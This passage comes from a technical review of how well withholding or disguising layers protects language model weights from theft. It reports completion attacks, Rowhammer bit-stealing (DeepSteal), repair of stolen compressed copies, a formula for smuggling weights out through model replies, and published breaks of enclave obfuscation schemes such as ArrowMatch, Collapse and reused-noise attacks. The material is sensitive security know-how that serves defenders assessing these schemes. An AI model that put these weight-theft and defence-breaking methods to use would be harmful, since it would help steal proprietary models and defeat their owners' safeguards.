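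Across the four models, the rank correlation between this kind of cosine score and the loss after repair was between −0.21 and 0.36. A redundancy score is therefore a poor guide to which blocks are cheap to replace, even when the replacement is only a linear map. Su and colleagues propose a better score for a run of blocks:

s = Σ_t (g_t · δ_t)²

Here δ_t is the error left at token t after the linear repair, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that point. An error adds to the score only to the extent that the loss is sensitive to it. In the earlier example, where a later layer used only the second number, an error of (5, 0) would add nothing to the score, while an error of (0, 3) would. The score's rank correlation with the loss after repair was between 0.53 and 0.86.

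An owner could calculate this score from one forward and one backward pass through the model, then withhold the run of blocks with the highest score instead of the lowest. But the score measures only how well a linear map can replace the blocks, and an attacker can train a better replacement. The repair method also can't be used on a run that starts at the first block, so the score can't be used to assess the blocks that SOLID withholds.

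The arrangement of the missing blocks also matters. Removing two nearby blocks usually did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so withholding several blocks may protect a model even if each looks dispensable on its own. With eight or more blocks missing and nothing in their place, the least harmful choice was always two or three separate runs of consecutive blocks. When linear maps filled the gaps, it was one or two runs, because a single map could make up for the combined effect of neighbouring blocks.

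Scattered blocks may give better protection than a single run against an attacker who replaces them with linear maps. But they also let the attacker record the activations between them and train a separate replacement for each block, which could be easier than rebuilding a long run from only its inputs and outputs.

Attackers can also try copying or averaging the weights of neighbouring blocks, but one method may work where the other fails. Garcia found that averaging two blocks' weights could change a model's predictions far more than copying one block into the other's place. In CheckFree, however, averaging did better than copying, so an attacker has reason to test both.

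The best blocks to withhold also depend on what the owner wants to protect. Su and colleagues replaced 16 of the 64 blocks in Qwen3.8 27B with linear maps, using training questions from five multiple-choice tests to help choose the blocks. Average accuracy on those tests fell only from 72.8% to 66.8%, while perplexity rose from 10.1 to 27.6. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, the blocks that mattered least for perplexity were ones the models needed for MMLU. Removing them left MMLU accuracy at 24–28%, about the level of guessing, whereas removing the same number of deeper blocks left it at 67–68%.

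## How do compute and data grow with the missing share of a model?

A completion attack requires total compute equal to the number of training tokens times the compute per token. The compute per token can be calculated and depends only weakly on the missing share f. The number of tokens has to be estimated from experiments, few of which measure it directly.

### Compute per token

The figures in this part are derived, not measured. Training a model with N weights takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token, a rule of thumb from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws. Running text forward through the model takes 2N, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how the error depends on each layer's activations takes another 2N, as does calculating how it depends on the weights. The rule leaves out the attention operations whose number per token grows with the length of the text.

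An attacker who freezes the exposed layers doesn't need their weight gradients. They don't need activation gradients for the layers before the gap either, because nothing there changes. If a is the share of the weights that come after the gap, the cost per token is

2N + 2(f + a)N + 2fN = (2 + 4f + 2a)N

The compute needed is (2 + 4f)N when the gap is at the output end (a = 0). It rises to (4 + 2f)N when the gap is at the input end (a = 1 − f), because the gradients have to pass back through the whole model. An attacker who has the boundary activations can train the replacement without running the rest of the model, which takes 6fN. The table applies these formulas to a model missing 2 of its 80 blocks, so f = 0.025.

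| Method | Operations per token | With 2 of 80 blocks missing | Share of ordinary training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every layer | 6N | 6N | 100% |
| Freeze the rest, gap at the input end | (4 + 2f)N | 4.05N | 68% |
| Freeze the rest, gap at the output end | (2 + 4f)N | 2.1N | 35% |
| Regression between boundary activations | 6fN | 0.15N | 2.5% |

Regression takes extra compute because someone has to run the victim model to produce the activations. If the gap is at the input end, the run can stop right after it, which adds only 2fN, or 0.05N in the example. If the gap is at the output end, the text has to pass through the whole model. This adds 2N, so regression takes slightly more compute than training on the final output. The attacker can store the activations to avoid repeating the run on later passes over the text. For Llama 2 70B, which has a width of 8,192, storing the inputs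 and outputs of one gap as 16-bit numbers takes about 33 terabytes per billion tokens.

Except in regression, a larger gap hardly changes the compute per token. Withholding 20 blocks at the input end instead of 2 raises it by 11%, from 4.05N to 4.5N. Token counts vary far more, so total compute depends mainly on how many tokens the attacker needs. To repair models with missing layers, *Ghosted Layers* (Yun et al.) used about 65,000 tokens, and Shortened LLaMA, a 2024 pruning method, used 627 billion. These counts differ by a factor of nearly ten million, while the compute per token in the table differs by a factor of 40.

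### Data saved by each recovered layer

In the most direct measurements, from a power-analysis study by Qaiss and colleagues, an attacker who had recovered more layers needed fewer labelled images to train the rest. The reduction was substantial in all three networks they tested on CIFAR-10: a small eight-layer network with 550,000 weights, VGG-11 with 9.7 million, and ResNet-18 with 11 million.

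Layers differ greatly in size, so the study's count of layers doesn't measure the missing share. The published design of the small network is detailed enough to calculate f after each recovered layer.

| Layers recovered (of 8) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing share f | 99.8% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 74.7% | 47.9% | 0.2% |

An attacker with the first four layers, half of the total, still lacks 88% of the weights, so any savings from having those layers come from only 12% of the network. The seventh layer alone contains almost half of the weights. A curve of data against f would therefore look very different from a curve of data against the number of layers, and neither could be used to predict the other for a network with a different shape.

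Some missing weights don't affect a model's output because their inputs are always zero. In VGG-11, the attack recovered many such weights in one late layer incorrectly, yet the copy matched the victim model's accuracy.

Recovering each layer also costs the attacker money, and the number of power recordings needed grows exponentially with depth. It makes sense to stop when recovering the next layer would cost more than the images it saves. For ResNet-18, processing 200,000 simulated recordings took about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth more than $5,000, and the extraction still failed in the second-to-last layer. The last two layers hold about a fifth of the weights in the standard design. Labelled images to train them would probably cost less than another tenfold increase in recordings.

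Qaiss and colleagues also used the completed networks to make slightly altered images meant to fool the victim model. These images fooled it more often when the attacker had recovered more layers. With few recovered layers, the success rate fell towards that of a surrogate trained from scratch, even though every surrogate in this test had nearly the same accuracy as the victim. Extra training data can therefore restore accuracy when layers are missing without making the surrogate as useful for attacking the victim as one with more recovered layers.

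The missing layers are all at the output end, because power analysis has to start with the first layer. The results don't show how much data an attacker would need if the owner withheld the early layers. The networks are also small, and CIFAR-10 is an easy task with plenty of public images.

### Stealing some bits of every weight

An attacker can also steal part of each weight instead of some complete layers. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) did this with Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits stored above and below it. An attacker who runs a program on the same machine can therefore watch for flips in their own memory and infer the adjacent bits, which belong to the victim model.

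The victim models used 8-bit weights, which have 256 possible values. Each bit the attacker learns, starting from the top one, halves that number. The top bit gives the weight's sign and leaves 128 values, and the next bit leaves 64. Lower bits give little information without the higher ones, so Rakin and colleagues discarded them when the higher ones were missing.

They then trained a surrogate on 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They froze the weights they knew completely and gave the unknown ones random starting values. For the partly known weights, they added a penalty to the loss:

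λ Σ ‖W − W_mean‖, where W_mean = (W_min + W_max) / 2

W_min and W_max are the ends of each weight's possible range, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the weight towards the middle of that range. Any weight that training pushed outside its range was moved back. The last stage of training dropped both the penalty and this limit.

The table shows the surrogate's accuracy in percent after different numbers of attack rounds, using either the top bits alone or every usable bit.

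| Attack rounds | ResNet-18, top bits | ResNet-18, all bits | VGG-11, top bits | VGG-11, all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| 1,500 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| 3,000 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| 4,000 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| Victim model | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

After 4,000 rounds, or about ten days, the attacker had the top bit of over 90% of ResNet-18's weights. These bits made up 11.5% of all the model's bits, but they closed 78% of the gap between a surrogate built without stolen bits and the victim model. Collecting the other bits as well took 17 days and revealed the full value of more than half of the weights in each layer, but raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. In VGG-11, the extra bits raised accuracy by almost five points.

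The top bits also made the surrogate much better at producing altered images that fool the victim. The ResNet-18 victim correctly classified 62.6% of the images made with a surrogate built without stolen bits, but only 2.2% of those made with the surrogate built with the top bits.

This experiment used a fixed amount of data, so it shows how accuracy grows with the stolen share but not how many fewer images an attacker needs for each stolen bit. Better training can also replace stolen bits. In the paper's comparison on a larger network, WideResNet-28, the semi-supervised method MixMatch reached 93.2% accuracy without any stolen bits, while DeepSteal reached 90.4%. Rakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine the two methods.

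### Restoring a compressed copy

For language models, the closest equivalent is stealing a heavily compressed copy and repairing it with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests this on Qwen2-1.5B, an Alibaba model that normally uses 16 bits per weight. The method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, for up to four rounds in total. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast to run, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and retrain it.

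The repair used one billion tokens of public text and instruction data, about 0.014% of the seven trillion used in the original training. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and prediction loss on ordinary web text.

| Bits per weight | MMLU accuracy after repair | Loss after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original, no repair) | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
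| Random weights, same training | 25.6% | 6.07 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the thief takes 7% of the original file, and the rebuilt model scores 1.6 points below the original on MMLU. Random weights given the same training score no better than guessing, so nearly all of the knowledge came from the stolen 7%. The repair was less complete than the MMLU score suggests, because the loss was 3.69 instead of 3.28, which makes perplexity about 50% higher.

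The larger Qwen2-7B was repaired on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model. At 2.26 bits per weight, it scored 61.2% on MMLU, compared with 70.5% for the original. It lost more than the smaller model did at 1.15 bits, which suggests that the number of repair tokens matters a lot, although the models also differ in size.

These results can't be converted into a missing share of layers. Removing 93% of a model's bits leaves a rough version of every layer, whereas removing that share of its layers would destroy it. Much of the precision in a 16-bit weight adds little to the model's performance. As in DeepSteal, a rough copy of every weight was far more useful than its size suggests.

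This also affects how much a thief gains by taking only some layers. The study estimates the number of days needed to smuggle a model out through its own replies as

T = Mc / (ENs)

M is the model's size in bits, c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of the output that can carry concealed data. The example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights that returns only text, and a thief with 200,000 accounts. Stealing the whole model uncompressed would take 6,000 days. Leaving out a tenth of the layers would reduce this to 5,400 days, while compressing all the layers 32-fold would reduce it to 188. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the theft would succeed 0.25% of the time uncompressed, 0.45% with a tenth of the layers left out, and 83% with compression. A thief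 in this situation therefore has little reason to leave out layers, however useful a partial copy might be.

### Retraining budgets after pruning

Pruning studies remove layers and then train the shortened model, so they offer indirect evidence about how many tokens a completion attack needs. Gromov and colleagues used at most 328 million tokens, NVIDIA's *Puzzle* used up to 45 billion, and *Shortened LLaMA* used 627 billion. The researchers chose these amounts, and fewer tokens might have been enough.

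At the low-compute end, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between 12.5% and 25% of the blocks from four small instruction-tuned models and tracked six abilities. Mathematics and function calling (writing correct commands for other software) fell to between 0% and 7% of the original score in every model. The damage grew quickly with the number of missing blocks. With one of its 16 blocks missing, Llama 3.2 1B kept 35% of its mathematics score and at least 75% of its score on everything else. With two missing, it kept 7% of its mathematics score and none of its function-calling score. Many of the failures were formatting errors, since a program could read only 6% of its attempted function calls.

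Repairing Llama with one million tokens restored it to an average of 83% of its original scores across the six abilities. Mathematics recovered slowly, and 4.48 million tokens restored significantly more of it than one million did in three of the four models. Dhoka and colleagues had fitted curves to trial runs of at most 300,000 tokens to choose the training data for each model. These curves misjudged where more tokens would help because the runs were too short to show how slowly mathematics recovers. An attacker, or an owner simulating an attack, would make the same mistake by extrapolating from a short run.

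The choice of weights to train mattered too. In three of the four models, average retention was 5 to 18 percentage points lower when only the last three blocks were fully trained than when small added matrices were trained in every block. Most of the missing blocks were in the middle or later part of the network, so the layers on both sides had to adapt.

This repair was easier than it would be for some attackers because the training answers came from the intact model and the exercises resembled the tests. The researchers kept only answers that showed the desired skill, such as by reaching a correct final result. An attacker who can query the intact model can collect similar answers, but one who has stolen a few layers and can't run the full model would have to use other data.

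### A scaling law for pruned models

No published law seems to give the number of tokens an attacker needs as a function of f. The nearest thing comes from the group behind LLM-Streamline. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, pruned six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, removed 15–34% of each by deleting blocks, and trained what was left on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. They fitted the loss L with this formula:

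L − L₀ = ρ^g × N₀^(−δ) × (A / N₀^α + B / D^β + E)

L₀ is the intact model's loss, ρ is the share removed, N₀ is the original number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. For deleted blocks, g was 1.08 for the Llama models and 1.17 for the Qwen models, so the extra loss grew roughly in proportion to the share removed. The exponent β was 0.23 for Llama and 0.21 for Qwen, so training on more tokens reduced the loss slowly.

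Together, the two exponents imply that the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss rises steeply with the missing share. If the owner removes twice as much of a Llama model, the expression in brackets has to shrink by a factor of 2^1.08, or about 2.1, to keep the final loss the same. Only the term B / D^β depends on the amount of data, so D has to grow by a factor of at least 2^(1.08/0.23), or about 26. For the Qwen models, the factor is at least 48. More data can't reduce the other two terms, so beyond some missing share the original loss is out of reach.

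These factors are much less certain than the good fit suggests. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the Llama results, but a simpler one without N₀^(−δ) explained 93% and gave a β of 0.47. With that value, doubling the missing share requires at least 5 times as many tokens instead of 26.

The law also describes a different problem from completion, because a pruned model stays smaller than the original. This is probably one reason for the floor. An attacker who fills the gap with full-size blocks doesn't have this limit, since the right weights would reproduce the victim model exactly. However, Chen and colleagues again deleted the blocks whose removal did the least damage.

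No law based only on the missing share f can hold, because the position of the missing weights also matters. In the tests of SOLID, half a million examples could not make up for a single missing first block. If the law held down to small shares, the tokens needed for a given loss would fall by a factor of about 50,000 as the missing share went from 25% to 2.5%, and a gap of one or two blocks would take almost no training to repair. In *TensorShield*, a small, well-chosen set of weights protected an image classifier better than a much larger set from deep layers. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024), which proposes a scheme much like SOLID, reports resistance similar to that of its baselines with less than a tenth as many withheld weights.

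### The likely shape of the curve

For a gap at a fixed position, the evidence fits an S-shaped curve. The attacker needs little data when the gap is small and the missing layers are easy to skip or imitate. As the gap widens, the number of tokens needed rises steeply and then levels off, because an attacker who gets no help from the exposed layers can ignore them and either copy the whole model through queries or start from an open model. Completing a model is therefore never harder than the best attack on a completely withheld one.

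For the attack and amount of data in *CoreGuard*, the steep part of the curve probably lies where between a fifth and a half of the model is missing. More data would shift it to a larger missing share, and withholding layers that are harder to rebuild would shift it to a smaller one.

The curve also depends on how closely the surrogate must match the original. Martic and colleagues often needed far less training for partial recovery than for full recovery. Similar results come from models that lack knowledge rather than layers. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights whose training data contained only 3% of the usual amount of material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on everything. After the missing material was added back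 to its training data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Of 12 smaller models that had never seen astronomy, Rust or Chinese documents, 11 closed half of their gap with 1.9–7.5% of the tokens.

The model took longer to learn to write usable programs. When the Rust material returned to the training data, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After training on 13% as many tokens as the original run used, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. A network that is already capable can thus relearn something specific with little training, at least to a moderate standard. It is less clear that this applies to missing layers, since the Rust model had all its layers working while it learned.

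The derivation at the start shows what an owner would need for an excludability ratio of 0.1, which Long and colleagues consider out of reach for individuals. The ratio is the cost per token relative to 6N, multiplied by the attacker's tokens as a fraction of the original training tokens. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the first 2 of its 80 blocks are withheld, an attacker who freezes the other blocks reaches a ratio of 0.1 only after 2.2 trillion tokens. If the last two blocks are missing instead, it takes 4.3 trillion tokens, and with regression it takes more than the original 15 trillion.

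Even the 627 billion tokens for Shortened LLaMA are well below this. If the attack needed 45 billion tokens, the most that *Puzzle* used, the ratio would be 0.002. For a model with 70 billion weights, training on that many tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly 8,900 hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A few hundred rented GPUs could finish in two days. Completing a large model with two blocks withheld would therefore take a lot of compute only if those blocks were far harder to relearn than anything in these pruning studies. Long and colleagues measured the 60% for mismatched layers in a model where every boundary was wrong, so it is weak evidence about a small gap.

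### Frontier models

Extrapolating these results to the largest models is unsafe, and the direction of the error is unclear. When Chen and colleagues fitted their law to smaller models and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, the predictions for deleted blocks were worse than guessing the average. The law was better at predicting how quickly the loss would level off. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, because the group estimated that training a 70-billion-weight model on one billion tokens would take about 1,000 hours on its four GPUs.

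Some evidence suggests that larger models are easier to restore. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compression distorted the weights of larger models less, and Llama 3 70B showed almost no increase in error down to 0.1 bits per weight. The researchers measured only the error in the weights and didn't test whether the compressed 70B model still worked. In the experiments on missing knowledge, the training needed to relearn a fact fell by about half for each tenfold increase in model size, when the models started equally far from the right answer. But when Chen and colleagues repaired pruned models, the loss fell faster in the smaller ones.

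A frontier model's abilities also increasingly come from post-training, the stage after training on next-word prediction in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. Developers rarely publish the data, grading systems or practice tasks for this stage. Public text can teach a replacement layer to predict ordinary sentences, but it contains few examples of the long chains of reasoning that the original layers learned to support.

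The pruning results suggest that a surrogate would fall furthest behind here. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair their shortened Qwen3 8B, using more worked solutions and training all the weights helped, but the gap to the intact model still widened as both models were allowed longer reasoning. A surrogate that seems to nearly match the original on short questions could therefore be much weaker on hard problems.

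Attackers who can run the victim model can make up for the lack of public data by recording the model's reasoning and training on it. If they can also read the boundary activations, every reasoning step gives them direct examples of what the missing layers do. An attacker who stole some of the layers but can't access the running model can do neither. For the same missing share, these two attackers could need very different amounts of compute and data, and the difference is likely to be largest for models with the most extensive post-training.

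## Does disguising the exposed layers prevent completion?

Most newer enclave schemes for language models put every large weight matrix on the GPU in disguised form instead of withholding whole layers. The enclave keeps a small secret that makes the disguised weights usable. An attacker who can't undo the disguise can do no better than the black-box baseline, while one who can undo it gets nearly all the original weights and has little left to complete. Researchers have broken most of the disguises described below, usually by comparing the disguised weights with a public checkpoint.

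### Why the enclave keeps a secret instead of layers

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, blame the weakness of earlier schemes on the enclave's low speed. An enclave that runs the withheld layers itself can hold only a few, too few to stop a completion attack. The group therefore looked for a way to protect every layer without doing any large multiplication in the enclave.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying activations by weights makes up about 66% of a transformer's operations. Multiplying activations by each other in attention makes up about 25%, and everything else, such as normalization, makes up less than 8%. The GPU usually does both kinds of multiplication, and the enclave does the rest.

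The enclave also has to prepare the GPU's inputs or correct its outputs, which is worthwhile only if it takes much less computation than the multiplication. For l tokens and a square weight matrix of width n, the multiplication takes about n²l operations. Reordering or rescaling the result takes about nl, which is roughly 4,096 times fewer at a width of 4,096.

Reordering is the simplest disguise. Each row of a weight matrix belongs to one entry of the input. Suppose the input is x = (2, 5) and the matrix is W = [1 0; 3 4], so the correct output is xW = (17, 20). The owner swaps the two rows and gives the GPU W′ = [3 4; 1 0]. An attacker who feeds in x gets (11, 8). The enclave knows about the swap, so it feeds in (5, 2) and gets (17, 20). With a permutation matrix Π, which reorders the entries of a vector, the general rule is

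(xΠ)(ΠᵀW) = xW

At a width of 4,096, there are more than 10^13,000 possible orders, too many to try. Yet the enclave can store the right one in about 6 kilobytes, while the matrix takes 34 megabytes in 16-bit numbers.

### Permutations, scaling and masks

TransLinkGuard gives each transformer block its own secret order. The GPU can run the attention part on reordered inputs because the two reorderings cancel, as in the example. In the feed-forward part, the enclave converts the activations from one block's order to the next. To hide this step from the GPU, the enclave adds random noise m to the activations before the last multiplication and subtracts the noise's effect, mW, afterwards. Li and colleagues report that attackers did barely better than the black-box baseline and that the model's accuracy did not change.

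CoreGuard uses the same kind of permutation but applies one order to all the layers it disguises, so the enclave should only need to reorder activations where the disguised layers begin.

Other schemes multiply the weights by secret numbers, and the enclave divides the outputs by the same numbers. SOTER uses one number per layer and changes it periodically. TSQP (2025), a scheme for models with low-precision weights, builds the secret number into the scale factor that such models already use.

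A third approach is to add a mask R to the weights. A completely random mask would hide them very well, but to correct the output the enclave would have to compute XR, which is as much work as the original multiplication XW. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a low-rank mask, R = ABᵀ, where A and B have r columns each. The enclave computes (XA)Bᵀ, which takes 0.2% of the operations of the full multiplication when the width is 4,096 and r = 4.

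LoRO also builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. Xiong and colleagues report a latency of 1.49×, compared with 112× for running the whole model in the enclave. In their tests, stolen models had an accuracy of 0.94×, compared with at least 3.37× under earlier schemes.

### The direction of a weight vector

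Each column of a weight matrix is a vector with a length and a direction. Reordering the columns changes their positions in the matrix and scaling them changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. The same is true of rows.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the columns' directions either. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the columns of fine-tuned models and those of the public models they came from. The average distance between a column and its original was 0.0006. The distance to the next closest public column was 0.80, and to a random one 0.995. An attacker can therefore match disguised columns to public ones by direction, much as Zhang and colleagues matched ShadowNet's filters. The public column's length also gives a good estimate of the secret scale factor, and a little training can correct the remaining error.

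Wang and colleagues tested this attack, ArrowMatch, on SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo. They attacked two language models (BERT and GPT-2), an image classifier (ViT) and a larger GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data. ArrowMatch recovered the weights with over 98% accuracy, and the surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times when the models had no protection. The researchers left out CoreGuard because its transform is the same as TransLinkGuard's.

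They then proposed ArrowCloak, which also changes the directions. It scales each column w_i and adds a multiple of one secret vector v, then shuffles the columns:

w_i → p_i w_i + q_i v

The enclave has to compute only one extra product, Xv. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than the black-box baseline. The researchers also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving "learning with errors" (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that contain small random errors. Much modern cryptography relies on LWE.

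### ArrowCloak's shared vector

ArrowCloak is weak because it adds multiples of the same vector to every column. Suppose two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the owner adds 5 and 7 times the vector (0, 0, 1). The results, (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 7), no longer resemble the originals, but their resemblance to each other reveals the added direction. An attacker can then ignore the third entry and recover both columns.

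In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used this to break ArrowCloak. They found the secret direction with a standard matrix decomposition, to within 0.032 degrees in the three models where they measured the error. They then removed that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, matched the remaining parts of the columns, and estimated the scale factors. The attack needs no queries or training data, and it took about 12 seconds on BERT.

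In six tests covering text and image classification, image segmentation and image generation, the attack put 99.92–100% of the columns back in the right place. The three rebuilt classifiers came within 1.6 percentage points of the original models' accuracy and gave the same answers as those models on 94.4–99.5% of inputs. In the examples shown, the rebuilt image generators produced the right subject but changed some details.

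Liu and colleagues also rejected the LWE argument. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like an LWE problem, but a security proof has to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. In every protected layer of BERT, the errors met the conditions that Wang and colleagues had checked, yet the attack still recovered every column's position.

An obvious repair is to use more secret vectors, which Liu and colleagues tested on BERT with SST-2. The last column compares the enclave's correction work with the work of doing all the protected multiplications there.

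| Secret vectors | Rebuilt model agrees with victim | Enclave's correction work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

SST-2 has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But at that point the enclave does as much arithmetic as if it ran the multiplications itself, so the disguise saves no computation. The 74% agreement at 256 vectors may also understate what an attacker could achieve, because this attack does no training. The attacker still knew where every column belonged and could have improved the rebuilt model by training it on a few hundred of the victim model's answers.

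### Which transforms can be secure?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for a limit on what cheap disguises can achieve. They found that seven published schemes use only four operations: reordering columns (Π), scaling them (D), adding a low-rank mask (L) and changing a small number of individual weights (S). They proved that any cheap combination of these operations, in any order, has the form

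W → (W + S + L) D Π

Stacking more of the same operations therefore doesn't create a new kind of disguise. This general form still reveals most of each column's direction, because S changes few entries, L affects only a few dimensions, and D and Π don't change directions.

Their attack, Collapse, takes advantage of a common precaution. Many schemes change the secret regularly, which gives the attacker several disguised copies of the same weights. Four copies are enough to separate the weights from the changing low-rank masks, so under these schemes, changing the secret more often can make theft easier. (The time-varying transforms for models split across machines use dense matrices that mix all the columns, so this analysis doesn't cover them.)

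Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had 1% of the training data. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Disguise | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four operations combined | 90.0% |
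| Everything withheld | 62.5% |

On BERT, with all four operations combined, Collapse put every column in the right place and recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly. For LoRO, the result was about 1.45 times the baseline, compared with the 0.94 times its designers reported. However, Zhou and colleagues tested each scheme's weight transform alone rather than the complete system.

They also proposed two stronger operations, which make each disguised column a mixture of two original columns and mix the rows in a similar way. Against this disguise, surrogates averaged 62.2%, about the same as the baseline. One BERT block took 903 milliseconds to run, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

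This is weak evidence of security, because Zhou and colleagues used the old attack without adapting it to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also looked safe against the attack it was designed to stop. Even the unadapted attack beat the baseline in some cases, such as on SST-2 with the smaller Qwen model, where it scored 66.9% against the baseline's 51.2%. The researchers claim no formal guarantee. Their analysis shows that one family of disguises fails but doesn't identify a family that works.

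### Reused noise

Unlike the attacks described so far, the one in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) doesn't rely on a public checkpoint. It targets the noise that TransLinkGuard adds when it reorders activations. The enclave needs the product mW for every new noise vector m. Computing this inside the enclave took more than 70 milliseconds per layer on Llama 3 8B, or over two seconds per token.

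A practical system would probably take a shortcut. The enclave could store K noise vectors and their products in advance, then mix them in random proportions each time. With K = 10, this cuts the time per layer from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds. But every noise vector is then a combination of the same ten, so the noise covers only ten of the layer's 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who sends the enclave about ten vectors of zeros gets pure noise back and learns which dimensions the noise occupies. The attacker can then filter it out and see where the enclave moves each entry.

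In a simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard, the attack recovered the secret orders exactly. It took 6.2 minutes per layer for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes per layer for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. At 6.2 minutes each, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

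Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer, and mixing a random subset of them each time didn't stop it. Fresh noise would stop it, but the delay before the first token would rise from 3.6 to 187 seconds for a 128-token prompt. The owner could also compute the noise in advance and use each vector only once, but for Llama 3 8B this would use up about 2.4 megabytes of stored noise per token.

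The attack requires more access than ArrowMatch because the attacker has to choose what the enclave receives instead of just watching. Someone who controls the device can do this unless the enclave checks its inputs.

### Victim models without a public checkpoint

An owner who trained a model privately from random weights is much safer from attacks that match columns. When Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-2 using a separately trained checkpoint with the same architecture, they placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the rebuilt model's accuracy was 51.8%, about chance. With the right checkpoint, they placed every column correctly.

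The table draws on the published attacks and on what seems likely from the mathematics. Entries marked "probably" are inferences that none of these papers tested.

| Scheme | Victim fine-tuned from a public checkpoint | No public checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | broken | probably weak |
| TransLinkGuard | broken | broken if it reuses noise |
| CoreGuard | probably broken | unknown |
| LoRO | broken | probably broken if its masks change |
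| ArrowCloak | broken | unknown |

Against SOTER, an attacker without a checkpoint would have to find only one number per exposed layer. A short training run could probably find these numbers, but the attacker would still lack the layers that SOTER keeps in the enclave.

LoRO doesn't reorder or scale the weights, so an attacker who has several copies of a matrix with different masks should be able to recover the exact weights without a checkpoint, using the calculation Zhou and colleagues use to remove the masks. This works only if the new masks occupy different dimensions from the old ones, which LoRO's reuse of factors might prevent. For ArrowCloak, the same calculation would leave the columns in an unknown order and with unknown scales.

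Fresh noise may not protect TransLinkGuard either. The GPU receives the input vectors of every block, with their entries in that block's secret order. Because of the residual connections, these vectors usually change little from one block to the next, apart from the order. An attacker could record them for many tokens and match each entry with the one in the next block whose values rise and fall with it. That would reveal how the orders are related, and least squares could then recover the remaining feed-forward matrix from its inputs and outputs.

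### Newer defences

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also mixes columns instead of only moving them. It combines repeated shuffling with Householder matrices, which reflect vectors and so blend their entries. The disguised output of one layer can go straight into the next, so the GPU needs the enclave less often. Wang and colleagues report that SLIM runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises.

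SLIM's abstract describes "robust security guarantees" and supports this with experiments, but it doesn't name a hard mathematical problem or a class of attacks that the scheme resists. Reflections and permutations preserve lengths and angles, so if SLIM does nothing else to the weights, each matrix keeps its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions). An attacker could try to match these values to those of a public checkpoint, much as ArrowMatch matches directions.

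*Amulet* claims provable security for the entire model, with only two exchanges between the enclave and the GPU per inference, however many layers the model has. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than tests against known attacks, but outside researchers need to check that its assumptions hold for real weights. ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument for its security, and Liu and colleagues published a working attack on it about a year later.

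## What alternatives are there to withholding a few layers?

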